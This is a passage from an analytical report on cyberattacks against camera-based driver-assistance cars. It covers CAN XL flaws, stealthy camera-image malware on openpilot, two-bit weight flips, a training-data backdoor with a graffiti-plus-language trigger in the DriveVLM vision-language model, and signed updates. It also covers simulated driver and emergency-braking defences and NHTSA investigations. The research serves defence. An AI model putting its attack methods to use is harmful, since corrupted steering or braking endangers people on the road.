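The lab reported "no limitations" but did not give a maximum steering angle or rate of turn for the high-speed test, or the force a driver would need to resist. The steering controller may still have applied a torque limit that the researchers did not reach or did not notice.

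The attack bypassed the neural network, since the researchers changed the angle after the vision software had run. A lane-centering system written entirely by hand would need a similar command channel and could be vulnerable in the same way.

Tesla fixed the chain of vulnerabilities that gave access to the computer. It told Tencent Keen Security Lab that updates in 2017 and 2018 had closed the main one before the lab reported this research, and that it had never seen a customer affected. The fixes do not by themselves change what the steering controller would do if an attacker found another way in.

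### Newer networks keep the old weakness

CAN XL, the latest version of the CAN bus, carries larger messages at higher speed, and its developers expect future driver-assistance systems to use it. Like the original, it is a shared network. *SoK* (2025), a survey of CAN security, concludes that an attacker on the bus can therefore still monitor traffic, impersonate other computers and replay old messages.

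Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports that a formal analysis found seven further flaws, all previously unknown. Such an analysis turns a standard's rules into a precise model and checks systematically whether any permitted sequence of events violates a security requirement. The researchers confirmed all seven flaws in commercial CAN XL hardware and demonstrated attacks on a test network that imitated a vehicle's.

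An attacker who controls one computer on the network could intercept and replace another computer's messages, send different information to different receivers, or force a chosen computer offline. If the network is badly separated, an attacker who controls the entertainment unit could replace steering commands without breaking into the driver-assistance computer. Several of the attacks were faster and harder to detect than their equivalents on the original CAN bus.

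All seven flaws require prior access to the network, so they do not give an outsider a way into the car. CAN XL is not yet widespread in production vehicles, which leaves time to change the standard. One hardware maker has already released a fix.

The team recommends message authentication, among other measures. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code for each message, and the receiver rejects any message with a wrong code. An entertainment unit without the key could then no longer impersonate the driver-assistance computer. Authentication would have done much less against Keen Lab's attack if the altered program had been able to use the key, because the program would have produced a valid code for the false steering angle.

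### False camera data inside the computer

Malware on the driver-assistance computer can also alter the images on their way to the neural network, without changing the command software. The rest of the system then responds correctly to a false scene. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack of this kind on openpilot 0.8.9, designed to make the vehicle ahead seem farther away than it was so that the car would fail to brake.

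The malware stays inactive until the car is catching up with another vehicle and is close to it, for instance less than two to three seconds behind. It then changes pixels only in the part of the image that contains that vehicle. Each pixel changes by no more than 1.5% of its range, which is too little for most people to notice. As the vehicle moves or grows in the image, the malware moves and enlarges this pattern of changes to match.

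This has to happen between one image and the next, which leaves 50 milliseconds at 20 images a second. On a real comma.ai device, finding the vehicle took about 10 milliseconds and updating the pattern about 1.5, so the calculation is fast enough to run during a drive.

Zhou and colleagues compared the attack with three simpler versions, using 1,000 simulated runs for each. The car approached a slower vehicle from 75 metres away at 60 mph (97 km/h). They switched off the simulated driver and emergency braking.

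| Change to the image | When the attack ran | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixel values | At risky moments | 0.7% |
| A quick, one-step calculation | At risky moments | 16.2% |
| Optimised pattern | At random times | 3.5% |
| Optimised pattern | At risky moments | 100% |

Random pixels had almost no effect, so poor image quality alone did not cause the collisions. The same optimised pattern was also nearly harmless when applied at random times, probably in part because those attacks lasted at most 2.5 seconds.

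To make a collision unavoidable, an attack must prevent braking until the car no longer has enough room to slow down. In one scenario, the vehicle ahead travels at 35 mph, and the gap shrinks by 11.2 metres every second. At openpilot's braking limit of 3.5 m/s², the car needs a gap of 11.2² / (2 × 3.5), or about 18 metres, to slow to the same speed. If the attack begins when the car is 2.5 seconds behind, at a distance of 67 metres, and the car holds its speed, the attack must prevent braking for (67 − 18) / 11.2, or about 4.4 seconds, before braking within that limit can no longer avoid a collision.

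The attack works without hard acceleration, so a limit on acceleration offers little protection. Openpilot's command limits are inactive by default in this simulator because its commands do not pass through the panda. Zhou and colleagues rebuilt the limits and repeated the attack, again with emergency braking off but now with a simulated driver who never noticed the attack. Every run still ended in a collision.

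Tests on real images suggest the attack works there too, but this evidence is less complete. On 200 recorded highway videos, the attack shifted the estimated distance by 4.9 metres on average, and by 18.7 metres when the other vehicle was within 20 metres. Random pixels shifted it by 0.15 metres. In a car park, with both vehicles stationary and 10 to 50 metres apart, the average shift was 16.2 metres. For safety reasons, the researchers did not try to cause a collision on the road.

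Radar did not prevent the collisions in simulation. The software that combined radar and camera data expected a certain amount of random error in each measurement, and the researchers designed the attack to stay within that amount, so a steady error in one direction can pass as ordinary noise. Compressing the images or reducing their number of colours weakened the attack at some settings, but at those settings the car also got into danger even without an attack.

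Anyone who can install this malware could change the acceleration command instead of the images. When the researchers set the command to the maximum permitted acceleration, the car crashed sooner, but its speed also changed more noticeably. Altering the images gives the attacker no more control over the car, but it makes the attack harder to recognise because the car drifts into danger and every command matches the network's output.

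### Two flipped bits in the neural network

A neural network's parameters are also data in the computer's memory. An attacker who changes them can make the network's output wrong without altering the camera images or any program. Zhao and colleagues looked for the smallest change that could cause a crash and found that, in simulation, changing two carefully chosen bits was often enough.

A bit is a single 0 or 1, and its effect depends on its position. The older openpilot model stores each parameter as 32 bits. One bit gives the sign, eight set the scale, and the other 23 hold the digits. If a parameter is 0.05, flipping the sign bit makes it −0.05, flipping one of the scale bits makes it 0.8, and flipping the last digit bit changes it by less than a millionth of its value. Nearly all of the most damaging flips that Zhao and colleagues found were in the sign and scale bits.

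The attack uses two bit flips because common error-correcting memory repairs a single wrong bit but can only detect two. A computer that stopped using the model as soon as it detected the error would not be affected in the same way, which suggests a defence.

The model the researchers studied has more than 53 billion possible pairs of bits, so trying pairs at random is impractical. They first ranked the parameters by their influence on the accuracy of the planned path and kept the top 100. They then tested bit flips in those parameters on recorded drives and selected the flips that moved the path furthest in a chosen direction, such as forwards or to the left.

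The damaged model ran in 400 closed-loop simulations, 20 for each combination of four traffic scenarios and five types of fault. The car started at 35 mph (56 km/h), 50 metres behind another vehicle.

| Bits flipped | When | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Two at random | Risky moment | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
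| Two at random in the 20 most influential parameters | Risky moment | 1.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Two selected by the search | Random time | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Two selected by the search | Risky moment | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Flipping random bits in the model caused no more lane departures than leaving it undamaged. Knowing which parameters were influential added very little to the damage, most of which came from selecting the exact bits to flip. The comparison slightly favours the search for those bits, however, because it could flip scale bits, whereas the simpler methods flipped only sign bits.

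Timing mattered much less here than in the attack on camera data, because a fault that starts at a harmless moment is still present when traffic becomes dangerous.

Steering faults led to hazards fastest. When the researchers chose bits to push the car to the right, it left the lane in every run, after an average of 1.3 seconds. Faults meant to cause acceleration took 4.7 seconds on average to produce a hazard.

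These figures come from openpilot 0.8.9, an older version with separate planners. A smaller version of the test used openpilot 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network and stores its parameters as 16-bit numbers. With faults meant to cause acceleration, the car came too close to the vehicle ahead in 35% of runs, left its lane in 50%, and had no side collisions. The newer design was still vulnerable, but this test covered only two scenarios and did not include faults chosen to affect steering.

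Zhao and colleagues do not report whether openpilot's command limits were active. Zhou and colleagues, who used the same version of openpilot and the same simulator, had to rebuild the limits themselves, so the limits may well have been off in Zhao and colleagues' tests. That could have made some crashes faster or more frequent than in a real car.

The limits might not have prevented the lane departures, since steering within them can take a car over the lane line in less than 1.3 seconds.

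The study also does not show how an attacker would flip the chosen bits, because it changed the parameters in software instead of disturbing the memory of a working car. An attacker who can already write to the model file could replace the entire model rather than flip two bits.

### Backdoors planted during training

An attacker who can influence a model's training can plant a backdoor without access to any car. A backdoor is a hidden response that a network learns from manipulated training examples. The attacker adds a particular feature, the trigger, to some of the examples and pairs it with a wrong answer. The network learns the normal task from the clean examples, so it behaves normally until the trigger appears, and then gives the wrong answer.

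In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in DriveVLM, a driving model that takes in both images and text. The trigger required both graffiti on a wall and an instruction in a different language from the usual one. On the larger version of the model, the backdoor produced the attacker's chosen output in 90% of cases with the trigger and never without it, averaged across training sets in which 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the examples were manipulated.

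The model's normal performance did not suffer and improved slightly on most measures, so a developer checking only for a drop in test scores would have found no reason for concern. But measures such as BLEU-1, which Wang and colleagues used, compare the words of the model's answer with those of a reference answer and do not measure how a car would drive.

This result does not carry over directly to level-2 cars on the road. The attack needs text input, which many level-2 systems do not have. Even 2.5% is also a large share of a carmaker's data, since an attacker would have to get 25,000 manipulated recordings into a training set of a million short ones. The attacker would need fewer if they corrupted a smaller dataset used for a final round of training or had help from someone inside the company. A backdoor with a purely visual trigger is possible in principle, but the experiment used DriveVLM,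 which is not a production level-2 system, and does not show how well such a backdoor would work in one.

Backdoors are hard to find by testing because the tester does not know what to look for. Suppose cars encounter a certain trigger once every million miles. Ten test cars that each cover 300 miles a day would take almost a year, on average, to encounter it once. A fleet of 100,000 customers' cars, each driven 30 miles a day, would encounter it about three times a day.

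### One update, many cars

A model update goes to every car that uses that version. If the model contains a harmful error, whether an attacker planted it or the maker overlooked it, all of those cars will tend to make the same mistake in the same kind of scene. By contrast, a patch on the road affects only the cars that pass it, and a device plugged into a diagnostic port affects one car.

Zhou and colleagues include this possibility in their threat model. An attacker who compromised the update system could install the camera malware on many cars, activate it on the same day, and change the update settings so that the cars no longer received a repair. They did not attack an update server, so their experiments do not show how difficult that would be.

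Fleet-wide access has a precedent in conventional software. Miller estimates that he and Valasek could have reached any of 1.4 million vehicles from his living room, if it was switched on. Fiat Chrysler recalled that many vehicles. During their research, they attacked their own Jeep hundreds of times, and it never sent the company a problem report.

Carmakers can protect updates by digitally signing each file with a secret key and having the car install only files with a valid signature. *Tesla Gateway ECU Vulnerability*, an advisory from the US government agency CISA, describes a flaw in how the Model S gateway validated its software, which gave attackers access to the CAN bus. Tesla then added signature checks to the gateway.

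In 2017, Nie and colleagues got past the new check without breaking its cryptography. They found a mistake in how the gateway handled update files and used it to run their own code. The door and light controllers behind the gateway did not verify signatures and checked files only for accidental errors, so one mistake in the gateway exposed several other computers.

Updates also let a carmaker repair cars quickly. According to Tencent Keen Security Lab's *New Car Hacking Research* (2017), Tesla sent out fixes for that attack in July 2017 and soon reported that most of its active cars had them.

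A signature proves that the maker approved a file, but not that the file is safe. It would stop an outsider from replacing the model in transit, but it would not stop a model with a backdoor if the maker had trained it on manipulated data and signed it without knowing about the backdoor.

The damage also depends on what the update can change. If it corrupts only the model, the command limits still apply. A malicious update to the driver-assistance software could send false commands directly, as Keen Lab did. If the update also reached the actuator controllers and they accepted unsigned code, the attacker could remove the limits.

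## How far the driver and emergency braking contain a wrong command

If a wrong command passes the limits in the software, the driver can still prevent a crash by steering or braking, and automatic emergency braking can still stop the car before it hits something. Both need time to act, and how much time they have depends largely on whether the error affects the car's speed or its steering.

### Time to collision

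Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which that gap is shrinking. If a car at 50 mph (22.4 m/s) is 60 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s), the gap shrinks by 8.9 metres every second, so the time to collision is 60 / 8.9, or 6.7 seconds. If the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 22 metres before braking begins. The remaining 38 metres are more than enough, because braking at 6 m/s² slows the car to the other vehicle's speed before the gap shrinks by another 7 metres.

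If the vehicle ahead is stationary, the car covers the same 60 metres in only 2.7 seconds. A driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds has about 4 metres left and hits the vehicle at almost full speed. A computer that immediately applied full braking, at 9.8 m/s², would stop the car in about 25 metres.

Steering errors leave the driver less time. At 30 m/s, the small curvature error from the earlier examples takes a car to the lane line in 1.4 seconds, before a driver with a 2.5-second reaction time has responded. Emergency braking may not help either, because it responds to objects in the car's path, and an empty neighbouring lane has none.

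### Errors injected into openpilot

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, by Chen, Xiao and colleagues, measures how often these protections prevent an accident when openpilot's perception is wrong. The researchers ran openpilot 0.9.7 in the MetaDrive driving simulator. In each of six scenarios, the car travels at 50 mph and approaches a slower vehicle from 60 or 230 metres away. In four of them, that vehicle holds a steady speed, speeds up, slows down or brakes suddenly to a stop. In the fifth, another vehicle cuts in, and in the sixth, the nearer of two vehicles ahead moves out of the lane. They ran each scenario ten times from each distance, which gave 120 runs for each type of error.

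The researchers did not show openpilot any patches. They changed the network's output directly, by amounts taken from earlier research on attacks:

- For false distances, the vehicle ahead seemed 10 metres farther away than it was once the true gap fell below 80 metres, 15 metres farther below 25 metres, and 38 metres farther below 20 metres.
- For false curvature, the desired curvature changed while the car drove over the area of an imaginary patch, by an amount equivalent to up to 10 degrees of steering.
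- A mixed attack combined the two.

If the 10 degrees refer to the steering wheel, the example car from earlier sections would accelerate sideways at about 2.1 m/s² at 50 mph and reach the lane line in 0.9 seconds.

The simulated driver follows fixed rules and waits 2.5 seconds before reacting. The driver brakes hard without changing the steering after a collision warning, an unexpected acceleration, excessive speed, a cut-in or a gap shorter than a car. The driver steers back to the centre of the lane after a lane departure warning or when the car comes within half a metre of a lane line.

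A command check imitates openpilot's firmware limits. Emergency braking works in three stages, with thresholds that depend on the car's speed. At 50 mph, it applies 90% braking when the time to collision falls below 5.9 seconds, 95% below 3.9 seconds and full braking below 2.3 seconds. Chen and colleagues tested the emergency braking with the corrupted data that openpilot received and with data from an independent sensor.

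| Protection | Accidents prevented, false distance | False curvature | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Driver alone | 40% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| Driver and command check | 45% | 45.83% | 38.33% |
| Emergency braking, corrupted data | 19.17% | 40% | 25.83% |
| Emergency braking, independent sensor | 100% | 40.83% | 41.67% |
| Driver, check and braking on corrupted data | 50.83% | 47.27% | 50% |
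| Driver, check and braking with independent sensor | 100% | 53.33% | 51.67% |

Each figure comes from 120 runs, so two results can differ by about 12 percentage points by chance. Most of the differences in the false-curvature column are therefore too small to interpret. The differences between 19% and 100% for false distances are far too large to be due to chance.

### Why the independent sensor matters for false distances

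Emergency braking prevented every accident when it had its own sensor, but fewer than one in five when it used the corrupted distance. The difference arises because the system decides whether to brake by comparing the time to collision with set thresholds. If the car is still doing 50 mph and is 19 metres behind a vehicle doing 30 mph, the true time to collision is 2.1 seconds, and the system should brake fully. The corrupted distance of 57 metres gives a time of 6.4 seconds, so the system does not brake.

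The perfect score is partly due to how early this version of emergency braking acts. Its thresholds depend on the car's own speed, not on the difference between its speed and the other vehicle's. In the example, the first stage begins at a gap of about 53 metres, although a car braking at 8 m/s² needs only 5 metres to match the other vehicle's speed. A carmaker worried about false alarms would probably set the system to brake later, which would leave less margin.

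The driver alone prevented 40% of these accidents. (The published outcomes for this case total only 92%, probably because of a misprint in the share of collisions.) Waiting also made matters worse, because once the gap had shrunk to about 2 metres, openpilot could no longer detect the vehicle ahead and accelerated into it.

A false distance could also take the car out of its lane. Without any protection, 17.5% of accidents were lane departures, because the car entered bends too fast or changed lanes to avoid a vehicle that had cut in. An error in speed control can become a steering problem, which gives the driver less time to react.

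### Why false curvature is harder to contain

No combination prevented much more than half of the accidents caused by false curvature. Adding an independent sensor to emergency braking made almost no difference, because the sensor measures the gap to the vehicle ahead and that measurement was already correct.

Chen and colleagues explain that emergency braking prevented some lane departures because the car was also accelerating towards the vehicle ahead, which triggered the brakes and stopped the car before it left the lane. All six scenarios include a vehicle ahead. On an empty road, the same steering error would not trigger emergency braking, so the 40% should not be expected there.

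The driver's reaction time mattered more. The researchers repeated the tests with the driver as the only protection:

| Reaction time | False distance | False curvature | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 53.33% | 77.50% | 70.83% |
| 1.5 s | 55% | 55.83% | 70% |
| 2.0 s | 55% | 58.11% | 68.33% |
| 2.5 s | 40% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| 3.0 s | 43.33% | 52.50% | 60.83% |
| 3.5 s | 41.67% | 40% | 53.33% |

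For false curvature, cutting the driver's reaction time from 3.5 seconds to 1.0 second raised prevention from 40% to 77.5%. More than half of that gain came between 1.5 and 1.0 seconds. A driver watching the road with both hands on the wheel might react within 1.0 second, but one who first has to look up and take hold of the wheel probably would not.

A driver who waits 2.5 seconds would be far too late if the car reached the lane line in 0.9 seconds and kept turning. The simulated driver still prevented almost half of the accidents, which suggests that many of the drifts were slower than calculated above, or that openpilot partly corrected them after the imaginary patch.

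The test may also have been easier for the driver than a real patch would be. It changed the desired curvature but not the lane lines that openpilot detects, so a warning based on those lines could still work, unlike the warning in the Camry test by Sato and colleagues.

Grip had little effect until the road became very slippery. With the driver, the command check and emergency braking that used corrupted data all active, the prevention rate for false curvature was 47.27% at normal friction and 45.83% at half that, which is roughly the friction in heavy rain. It fell to 18.33% at a quarter of normal friction, roughly that of ice.

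### When braking and steering conflict

Under the mixed attack, the driver alone prevented 69.17% of accidents. Adding the command check and emergency braking lowered that to 50% with corrupted data and 51.67% with an independent sensor.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the simulator giving emergency braking precedence over the driver, because most accidents under the mixed attack are lane departures, which require steering. Braking shortens the sideways drift but does not correct the car's direction. Suppose a car at 50 mph points 2 degrees away from the direction of its lane when full braking begins. It moves 0.9 metres sideways in the roughly 25 metres it needs to stop, enough for the example car to cross the lane line from the centre.

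Emergency braking can't be the whole explanation for the drop, because the driver and the command check together had a prevention rate of only 38.33% with emergency braking off. Adding emergency braking raised that rate, which weakens the case that it caused the drop. The check has the lowest priority, so it should not override the driver, and it made little difference when only the distance or only the curvature was wrong. The study does not explain the drop.

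The conflict between steering and braking also depends on how the simulator combines them. In a car with a mechanical steering link, the driver can steer while the computer brakes, as long as the tyres have enough grip for both. A steer-by-wire car is closer to the simulator, because software controls how the driver's input turns the wheels.

The tests also included a learned backup, a small neural network that received correct sensor data and took over when its commands differed too much from openpilot's. In runs with false distances, it reduced forward collisions to 1.67%, but the car left its lane in 65.83%. Overall, the backup prevented fewer accidents than the simulated driver did.

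### What the simulation leaves out

The researchers ran the experiment entirely in simulation and wrote the errors into the network's output themselves, so it measures what happens after a patch has worked but not how often patches work. They could not vary the light in MetaDrive without disrupting openpilot's normal driving, so they tested slippery roads but not poor visibility.

Openpilot crashed in 12 of the 120 runs without an attack. Ten of these crashes occurred in the 20 runs where the vehicle ahead braked to a stop, typically when it braked in a bend. The other two occurred in two different scenarios. The protections were therefore partly compensating for openpilot's ordinary weaknesses.

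The modeled driver always notices the trigger, waits exactly 2.5 seconds and responds correctly. Real drivers sometimes respond sooner because they saw the problem coming, and some do not respond at all. If a quarter of drivers failed to react, the best false-curvature result would fall from 77.5% to about 58%.

### Whether emergency braking is independent in real cars

Emergency braking can use the same sensors and neural network as adaptive cruise control, even though carmakers treat it as a separate function. According to Zhou and colleagues, most emergency braking systems combine camera and radar data to predict a collision, and they act partly on the same detection of the vehicle ahead that adaptive cruise control uses. An error in that detection could affect both functions.

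NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes emergency braking in Teslas as distinct from Autopilot and other driver assistance, active whether or not they are on, and accompanied by sounds and visual warnings. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 in favour of cameras alone. In a car without radar, emergency braking has its own logic but no second kind of sensor to measure distance. Tesla does not publish enough about its software to establish how much of the perception emergency braking shares with Autopilot.

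Radar does not guarantee protection either if software merges its data with a corrupted camera estimate, as the camera-malware experiment showed. The independent sensor that worked so well for Chen and colleagues fed emergency braking directly, bypassing openpilot's corrupted estimate.

A driver also cannot assume that emergency braking is available. Chen and colleagues note that some cars disable it completely while driver assistance is on. In the United States, NHTSA has announced a two-year extension of the deadline for carmakers to comply with the rule that makes emergency braking compulsory (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*).

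### Drivers who had time and did not use it

Unlike many emergency-braking systems, the driver does not depend on the car's camera. A driver who is watching the road can see the car leaving its lane even when the pattern causes the network to misread the scene, but drivers do not always pay attention.

In the essay *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman argues that people grow complacent as automation becomes more reliable. If a car has stopped correctly at 999 stop signs, its driver is unlikely to be ready to brake at the thousandth. Koopman also says that a drive can go from normal to a fatal crash within seconds, while a driver whose mind has wandered may need tens of seconds to understand the situation again. These are an expert's judgements, not experimental measurements, but they raise a difficulty for a model with one fixed reaction time, because a rare attack on an otherwise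 reliable car would tend to come when the driver is least prepared.

US crash investigations show that long delays do occur. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes the regulator's analysis of 956 reported crashes involving Teslas. NHTSA set aside 489, for example because it had too little data or the other vehicle was at fault. It sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
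- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for instance in the wet.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer without meaning to.

NHTSA estimated how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes. It was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in 8. In the 59 crashes in the first two groups, a driver who reacted like the simulated one would have started braking with at least 2.5 seconds left.

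The sample includes only crashes, so it omits every driver who took over in time, and it cannot be used to estimate an average reaction time. It does show that some of the drivers who matter most, those who crash, fall outside the range of 1.0 to 3.5 seconds that Chen and colleagues tested.

NHTSA concluded that Tesla combined weak checks on drivers' attention with high control authority, meaning that Autopilot could do much of the steering and braking itself, and that this invited drivers to trust it too much. During an attack, greater control authority also lets a wrong command move the car further, while the driver may be slower to notice. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot to improve the warnings. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and opened another into whether the remedy was good enough.

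Tesla responded to Keen Lab's road-sticker attack by saying that drivers should always be ready to override Autopilot. Koopman accepts that drivers can handle predictable limitations, such as a lack of traffic-light recognition, but considers a sudden swerve that an ordinary driver can't correct in time to be a design defect. Blaming the driver, he argues, does not make it less dangerous. For the fastest steering errors in the previous sections, the arithmetic supports Koopman's position more than Tesla's.

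Letting the driver override the system also lets the driver's mistakes take effect. In the 111 crashes that followed an accidental switch-off, drivers may have thought the car was still steering. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a Model 3 that hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

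### Crashes in glare and fog

Glare, fog and similar conditions could impair the camera and the driver at the same time. NHTSA's open US investigation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) was on while such conditions impaired visibility.

FSD relies only on cameras. Tesla added software to detect when their view deteriorates and to warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software either missed the problem or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. NHTSA also describes other crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine cases.

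Low sun can dazzle the driver and the camera at the same time, so the driver may be least able to help when the network fails. A warning that comes one second before impact is also too late for a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to respond.

In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage of investigation. It covers 3,203,754 cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA was still gathering evidence in July, when its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for more about FSD's ability to detect poor visibility and alert drivers in time. Electrek reports that the request has 24 parts and demands an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar as a second sensor, but it does not show what the document concludes.

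In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into traffic violations with FSD on. Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a repost of a Xinhua news agency report, gives initial figures of 58 reports, 14 crashes and 23 injured people, across 2.88 million cars. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection on a red light and hit another vehicle. NHTSA is also looking at how the cars behave next to oncoming traffic and at railway crossings. At an intersection, the danger often comes from the side, where braking for a vehicle ahead offers little protection.

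### False braking

Thousands of Tesla owners have experienced phantom braking, a wrong but usually harmless speed command that suddenly slows the car on the motorway with nothing in front of it. NHTSA investigated complaints about it in 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. It counted about 25,900 incidents, nearly all from Tesla's own records, and found no collisions.

The car typically lost 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds. A drop of 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², just inside the 3.5 m/s² that openpilot's firmware permits. A vehicle following at a steady speed would come 6.7 metres closer in that time. Most motorway gaps are large enough for this, though a tailgating driver's might not be.

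Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to overrule the braking, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lanes. This kind of error is well suited to driver supervision because drivers can easily feel it and correct it within a few seconds with one simple movement.

Many of the incidents happened in sunshine, on roads with shadows across them. Some of Tesla's data was also consistent with a link to its switch from combined radar and camera to cameras alone in mid-2021. This suggests errors in perception, but NHTSA's summary does not establish a cause for each incident. Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring action, but noted that the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

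In the week before it announced that decision, NHTSA also closed its investigation into loss of steering control in 376,241 Teslas, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Those cars had the power-steering fault described earlier, which did not involve perception.

### Fatal crashes in late 2026

Emergency braking would probably have done little to prevent some recently reported crashes. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. A car's emergency braking keeps it from hitting what is ahead, but does not stop other cars from hitting it. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) covers a crash in New Jersey in which a Tesla crossed the median and killed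 a man.

The totals are harder to interpret because they can rise when more people use the system, and they include crashes that the system did not cause. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counts 236 crashes with Tesla driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal, the most for any month so far. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report further deaths in November.

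Federal records show that assistance was on in these cases, but redactions hide much of what happened. NHTSA's summaries of its investigations do not attribute any of the crashes or false braking to an attack. They are best read as evidence that ordinary errors reach the steering and brakes. An attack using a misleading pattern on the road would leave similar evidence, with assistance on, genuine messages on the network and a car in the wrong place. Someone with only the public version of a report would have little chance of telling such an attack from an ordinary error.

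## What changes when the same attacker faces each path

A camera-based level-2 car differs from a car with ordinary cruise control in at least two ways: a computer can steer it, and a neural network determines where it should steer. The Jeep takeover required only the steering interface, while the Dirty Road attack depended on both. Comparing an old car directly with a level-2 car would therefore attribute too much to learned perception, so it helps to include a third car that has computer-controlled steering but no neural network.

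### Three cars and three attackers

Suppose three cars have the same mobile connection, entertainment unit and CAN bus without message authentication. All three receive updates over the air and have an electric power-steering motor.

- The first car has ordinary cruise control. Its steering controller accepts no commands from other computers.
- The second has radar-based cruise control and parking assistance, all in hand-written code. Its steering controller accepts commands from the parking assistant at up to about 10 km/h.
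- The third has camera-based lane centering and adaptive cruise control with learned perception. Its steering controller accepts commands at motorway speed.

Each car faces the same three attackers. The first can only change what is on or beside the road. The second runs code on the entertainment unit and can send messages on the bus. The third can alter any software update and get the car to accept it.

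| Attacker | Ordinary cruise control | Radar cruise control and parking assistance | Camera-based level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the roadside | No effect on cruise control | Wrong speed or gap | Wrong speed or gap, and wrong steering at motorway speed |
| Code on the entertainment unit | Unwanted acceleration | Unwanted acceleration or braking, and steering at parking speed (or faster with a false speed reading) | Unwanted acceleration or braking, and steering at motorway speed |
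| Altered update | Unwanted acceleration, and steering through the power-steering motor | Unwanted acceleration, braking and steering | The same, or a wrong path by changing only the model |

The roadside attacker can't affect the first car's cruise control, because it measures only the car's own speed. The attacker could still mislead the driver, for instance with a fake road sign. The second car's radar measures something outside the car, and radar jamming is a known attack. A false or missing echo could make the car brake or fail to brake, but the radar doesn't affect the steering. The third car is the only one in which a change to the scene can turn the wheels at 108 km/h.

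With code on the entertainment unit, an attacker could try to imitate the first car's cruise control or another system that requests torque. The E-Gas monitor might not intervene, because it permits any torque that valid requests justify. In the second car, the attacker can also imitate the parking assistant, and a false speed reading makes this work at motorway speeds, as it did in the Jeep. In the third car, the attacker doesn't need a false speed reading but has to silence or imitate the lane-centering computer, which is already sending commands.

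The update attacker can eventually steer all three cars. Even in the first, the power-steering motor can turn the wheels if someone rewrites the software that controls it. In the third, the attacker can instead replace the model, which is a smaller target. This changes the car's path without altering the steering controller, but the command limits still apply.

The second car gains a steering interface. The third gains learned perception, but it also accepts steering at much higher speeds, so the comparison still mixes two changes. A car that found lane lines with a camera and hand-written code would separate them. The experiments described earlier didn't include such a car, but in Dirty Road a plain white line painted across the longest area succeeded in more than half of the scenarios. Such a line would probably also mislead many hand-written detectors, which search the image for painted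 lines, so that part of the risk comes from letting a camera steer at all.

On the shortest area, the plain line almost never worked, while the calculated pattern succeeded in about two thirds of scenarios. This gap is better evidence of what the network adds, because the researchers calculated the pattern from the network's parameters. A hand-written detector might have similar weaknesses, but an attacker would have to find them another way.

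### Rating one attack under ISO/SAE 21434

Carmakers can compare such attacks using ISO/SAE 21434, the industry's standard for cybersecurity engineering, which combines the harm an attack could do with how easy it is to carry out. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes the steps, which the Dirty Road patch can illustrate.

The assessor first identifies the asset, which here is the planned path. The damage scenario is that the car leaves its lane at speed and hits a barrier or an oncoming truck. The threat scenario is that an attacker corrupts the path through the camera. The assessor then rates the impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe. This one is severe because the crash can kill people.

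The assessor then describes the attack path, in which the attacker obtains a copy of the network, records the target road, calculates a pattern, prints it and lays it on the road. The assessor can rate the feasibility of this path by adding up points for time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity and equipment. More points mean a harder attack. In the standard's example scale, a total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

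The standard supplies the points for each level, but the assessor has to choose the levels. These choices are plausible for three versions of the same attack:

| Factor | First team to develop the attack, public network | Later attacker with a published method, public network | Later attacker, carmaker's confidential network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a month: 4 |
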